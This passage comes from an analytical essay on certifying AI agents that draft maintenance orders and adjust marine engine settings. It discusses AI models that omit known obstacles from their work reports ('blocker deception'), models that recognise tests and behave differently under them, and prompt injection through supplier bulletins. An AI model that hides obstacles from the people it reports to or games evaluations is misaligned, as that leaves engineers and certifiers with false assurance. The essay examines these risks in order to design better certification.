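Instruments can check many of the conditions in a camera's operational design domain, such as light and visibility. But no instrument can measure whether a piece of text, such as a note in an engine log or a supplier's bulletin, is within limits. The notes are free text, often by people writing in a second language, and suppliers send bulletins in their own formats.

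Text can also give the agent a new task, which a picture of a tanker can't do to the ship camera. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) that instructions hidden in a web page can take over an application that uses a language model to read it. An attacker could do the same through a supplier's bulletin. Even without an attacker, the agent might follow a genuine bulletin that tells engineers to cut the oil feed on a different engine.

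The company can restore much of this premise by restricting the inputs to numerical readings, coded alarms and checked manuals. That excludes the engineers' notes, which may contain the best clue to a fault. The restriction also works less well once the agent controls the engine, because the agent's own changes then affect the conditions it meets.

### Right once and right every time

Testers can cover a large domain only by sorting conditions into groups and assuming that the component behaves the same way within each group. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on whether language models behave this consistently. Eighteen models were given 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants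 that change details such as names, order or layout.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each of the four questions in a family. The five models averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

The researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary work. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models did.

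The pattern of the errors matters more to a certifier. Among the top 12 models, errors in a family were usually confined to one of its four questions. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, and the 18 together failed 78 of 108 tries at it. They failed only 11 of 324 tries at the other three. A tester who used only those three questions would have passed most of the models.

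Language models also normally choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was asked each question four times, it gave a mix of right and wrong answers to about 3% of the questions. For GPT-6.2 Astra the figure was 0.4%, so nearly all its errors recur on every try. Recurring errors are easier for a certifier to find and list, but the company can't catch them by running the agent three times and comparing the answers.

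A tester can still make the drafting agent's test reasonably representative by using many real log extracts, running each several times and adding variants of the important ones. The results of Kelly and colleagues also suggest a design requirement that the agent receive gauge readings as numbers rather than photographs, because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

### Errors that add up over a long task

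An agent that works for hours has more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model in which the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person h hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

2^(−t/h).

Suppose h, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is 24 hours. The agent would complete 97% of one-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 21 minutes or less. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), success rates fell slightly faster as tasks got longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that took people about an hour, and reached 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Newer agents manage far longer tasks, and METR's were mostly software tasks, so neither set of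 figures applies directly to engines. But an agent reported to manage day-long tasks may complete only half of them, and no classification society would accept that success rate for propulsion.

The company can split drafting into short tasks that each start from fresh readings, so that a mistake in one draft doesn't carry over to the next. This helps less when the agent controls the engine, because a bad setting stays in place after the software restarts.

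Long tasks also make people depend on the agent's own account of what it did. According to highlights reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models that OpenAI released in November were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". In an engine room, for example, an oil-pressure sensor might have sent no data since midnight. If the agent omitted this and reported that no maintenance was due, the chief engineer would have no reason to doubt it. A classification society should require ordinary software, not the agent, to print a list of missing data beside every draft.

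### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anybody intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

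It breaks the inference from test to use in a way that more testing can't repair. Let a be the share of test cases that the model treats as tests, f₁ its failure rate on those and f₀ its failure rate on cases that it treats as real. The tester measures

a f₁ + (1 − a) f₀.

Suppose a model treats 80% of the test cases as tests and the rest as real use. If it fails 0.1% of the first group and 2% of the second, the tester measures a failure rate of 0.48%. In service, where the model treats almost every case as real, it fails about 2% of the time. A million more test cases would only make the 0.48% estimate more precise.

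A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences.

There is good evidence that models detect tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, and OpenAI found more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested.

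The evidence that detection changes behaviour is more mixed. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose that line because it had seemed the most telling change in earlier experiments. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 models with public parameters. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 points when the researchers framed requests as hypothetical. In a set of harmful requests, only 21 of 140 effects of framing were statistically significant, but compliance rose by as much as 30 points. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and that Knecht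 and colleagues found that openly voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour.

A certifier shouldn't reject a model just because it recognises tests. It should run the same cases with and without telling the model that it is being tested, and treat any clear difference in the results as a sign that the test doesn't represent how the model behaves in use.

It can also make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional alignment tests with simulated everyday use. Signs of test awareness were 100 to 1,000 times more common in the traditional tests than in real traffic, whereas the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison, which found ordinary levels of awareness in most of the developers' safety tests. Such checks mostly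 count what a model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that all six models it examined also distinguished tests from real use internally, so a low count is only partly reassuring.

Recorded logs make a realistic test for the drafting agent because they look exactly like the logs it will read at sea. They don't work for an agent that controls the engine, because a recording can't respond to its actions. If the agent raises the oil feed but the next hour of the recording shows the old consumption, it may notice the mismatch and infer that it is being tested. The company then needs an engine simulator that responds correctly, followed by trials on a real engine with an engineer at the controls.

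### What has to stay the same

A stable version is the easiest premise to restore technically, but it may be the hardest to maintain commercially. A type approval normally lasts five years, while a model can be withdrawn within months of its release. In the summer of 2026, Kelly and colleagues used the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions. By the time they ran the final tests for their paper, published in November, Google had withdrawn the model and was redirecting requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

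Keeping a copy of the model on board avoids remote changes, but many developers of the strongest models don't provide the parameters. The company may have to choose between a better model that somebody else can replace and a weaker one that it can keep.

The approval must also specify the settings the model runs with. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for complete families fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. For mathematical and rule-following tasks, it fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. An owner might reduce the reasoning effort to save money, and the model's name and parameters would stay the same.

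Many agents keep notes for later tasks. If the engine-room agent writes "cylinder 4 alarm is usually false" and reads the note every morning, its behaviour changes even though every file the society approved is the same. The company should either clear the notes after each task or have an engineer approve them like any other software change.

### Four things to certify instead

Since no certifier can approve a general-purpose model for everything it might do, the certificate has to cover something narrower. There are four main candidates:

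| What is certified | What the certificate would claim | Main evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bounded application | This model version, with these tools and permissions, performs this task to a stated standard | Repeated tests on real logs, and checks of access rights | Other tasks, engines and versions |
| The developer's processes | The developer tests, records and corrects its models as it says it does | Audits of records and staff | Whether any particular model works |
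| An assurance case for one deployment | The agent is acceptably safe on this ship, under stated assumptions | An argument that combines tests, the crew's role and service records | Hazards that nobody thought of, and other ships |
| A limiter around the model | No command outside a stated range reaches the engine | Code review, tests at the limits, perhaps a proof | Harmful commands within the range, and bad advice |

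Approving one application is closest to ordinary type approval, but the approval is short-lived because any new model, new tool or different engine type requires more testing. A company whose model host retires a version every few months could spend much of its time on reapproval.

A process certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, remains valid through those changes, but it establishes so little about the product that it can only support another approval.

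An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. For the engine-room agent, the claim might be that engine failures are no more likely with the agent than with the chief engineer working alone. DNV lists assurance cases among the practices it wants to combine for AI. An assurance case can cover facts that a product test leaves out, such as how carefully tired engineers read a draft when it is their twentieth that week.

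In his presentation for DNV, Hafver lists "distributed responsibilities" among the difficulties of assuring AI and offers modularity as the answer. Modularity is hard to apply to an agent's model because DNV's assurance contracts depend on a guarantee from each supplier, and model developers guarantee very little about a customer's task. In a note on the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The company that builds the agent therefore has to produce its own evidence about the model.

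An assurance case can also be persuasive and wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe, and had missed the danger of fuel near a hot pipe. A classification society that reviews an assurance case should look for missing hazards itself, as well as checking the argument's logic.

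The limiter, by contrast, requires no assumptions about the model. It is a small conventional program between the agent and the engine, like the simple backup controller that Sha described. For example, it might keep the oil feed between 0.6 and 1.2 grams per kilowatt-hour and prevent it from changing by more than 0.05 in an hour. All four premises hold for the limiter, so a classification society could approve it much as it approves a pump controller.

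How well the limiter protects depends on its range. An oil feed of 0.6 may be fine with one fuel but too low with another that contains more sulphur, so the limiter has to account for the fuel. The sulphur figure must come from an engineer or a sensor, because if the agent supplied it, one mistake could make both the agent's setting and the limiter's range wrong. The limiter should also run on separate hardware that the agent can't reprogram.

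A limiter can't check a maintenance order, because no program can define a safe range for written advice. If the agent wrongly advises postponing a bearing inspection, only the chief engineer can catch the error.

### Which approvals survive the new permission

When the owner adds the tool for changing engine settings, each existing approval has to be checked against what it claimed:

| Approval | After the agent gains control of engine settings |
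|---|---|
| Drafting application | Survives only if drafting continues as a separate application without the new tool |
| Developer's process certificate | Survives, because it never covered the engine |
| Assurance case for the ship | The evidence on reading logs survives, but the main claim, the hazards and the crew's role need new arguments |
| Limiter | Wasn't needed before, and now needs its own approval |
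| Engine's emissions certificate | Survives as long as the settings stay within their certified range |

The last row is easy to overlook. Under the IMO's NOx Technical Code, an engine's technical file lists the settings that affect nitrogen oxide emissions and the permitted range for each. Earlier fuel injection can save fuel but raises these emissions. An agent told to save fuel could therefore take an engine out of its certified condition without damaging it. The limiter should enforce the ranges in the file, and ordinary software should record each adjustment in the engine's record book.

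The higher consequence category also means that the classification society now has to approve the system description and test programmes and send a surveyor to the tests. The owner can't treat the new tool as a routine software update, even if installing it takes only a few minutes.

A reasonable way to grant the permission is in steps. For the first months, the agent could propose each change and wait for an engineer to approve it (A2 in Bureau Veritas's codes). The company would log rejected proposals and what the engine did after accepted ones. The agent could then make small changes within the limiter's range without approval, starting with one setting on one ship. Each step would produce evidence for the next, although engineers may review proposals less carefully as they get used to good ones.

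If the developer replaces the model, the limiter's approval remains valid because it never depended on the model, but the application has to be tested again. The limiter is therefore the best choice for an owner who expects frequent updates, provided that the worst outcome the limiter allows is tolerable.

### Certifying the model or only its uses

Some people hold that only applications can be certified. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* that whether an output is harmful depends on context that is often unavailable to the model. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will use it for marketing or for fraud. In the engine room, a wrong answer about oil feed is a nuisance if it appears in a draft, but it may be expensive if it is issued as a command. DNV assesses the whole system, not only the AI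 component, for a similar reason.

Test results also support this position. Gemini 4 Argon tied for the best score for reasoning and language in *Humanity's First Exam*, with 88.9% of families completely right, but scored only 66.7% on vision. A single grade for the model would mislead a company that wanted to use it to read gauges from photographs.

Others want somebody to approve the underlying model, because its faults pass into everything built on it. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues made this argument in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). If 50 companies build marine applications on one model, 50 assessors may each test it for the same weakness, or assume that another assessor has done so. Perhaps none of them will have the access needed to study how the developer trained it. Assessors embedded at the developer can at least examine tendencies that would affect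 all 50 applications, such as hiding problems the model meets during a task.

Faults can recur across models from different developers. In 83 of the 122 question families where at least two models failed, one question accounted for at least half of the failed tries. An owner who replaces one model with another for safety may keep some of the same weaknesses.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. An assessor can establish facts about a model that every user needs, even though nobody can certify that it is safe for every use. Similarly, a classification society checks the strength and composition of steel before a shipyard uses it, and nobody treats the steel's certificate as approval of the ship. A model could have a similar record that lists its exact version, known faults, tendency to behave differently under test, and the conditions of each measurement.

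A model's behavior is harder to predict than this comparison suggests. Engineers can calculate the strength of a beam from the strength of its steel, but no formula converts a model's test scores into the failure rate of an engine-room agent. The record would therefore save each applicant some work, but every application would still need its own test. The record might be most useful after approval. If one company discovers that a model ignores missing sensor data, a classification society that knows which applications use that model can warn the other companies the same day.

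### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates many applications according to their use and places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025. They apply regardless of which product contains the model, so the exemption for marine equipment doesn't remove them.

Under Article 53, the developer must keep technical documents on the model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and the form of its inputs and outputs. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

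Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce EU-wide risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

This resembles a process certificate more than type approval. The developer does the work itself, the Act sets no pass mark, and no outside body has to approve the model before release. However, the EU's code of practice (2025), which developers may sign to show compliance, calls for independent evaluators in many cases. The European Commission also has stronger powers after release than a classification society. Since August 2026 it can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw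 it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The company building the engine-room agent would benefit mainly from the information it receives under Article 53. It could use this to choose a model and plan its tests, though the information wouldn't cover cylinder oil. But developers of free and open-source models, which a shipowner can most easily keep unchanged on board, don't have to supply it unless the model has systemic risk. A society could close this gap by refusing to approve an application until its maker provides equivalent information, either from the model's developer or from the maker's own tests.
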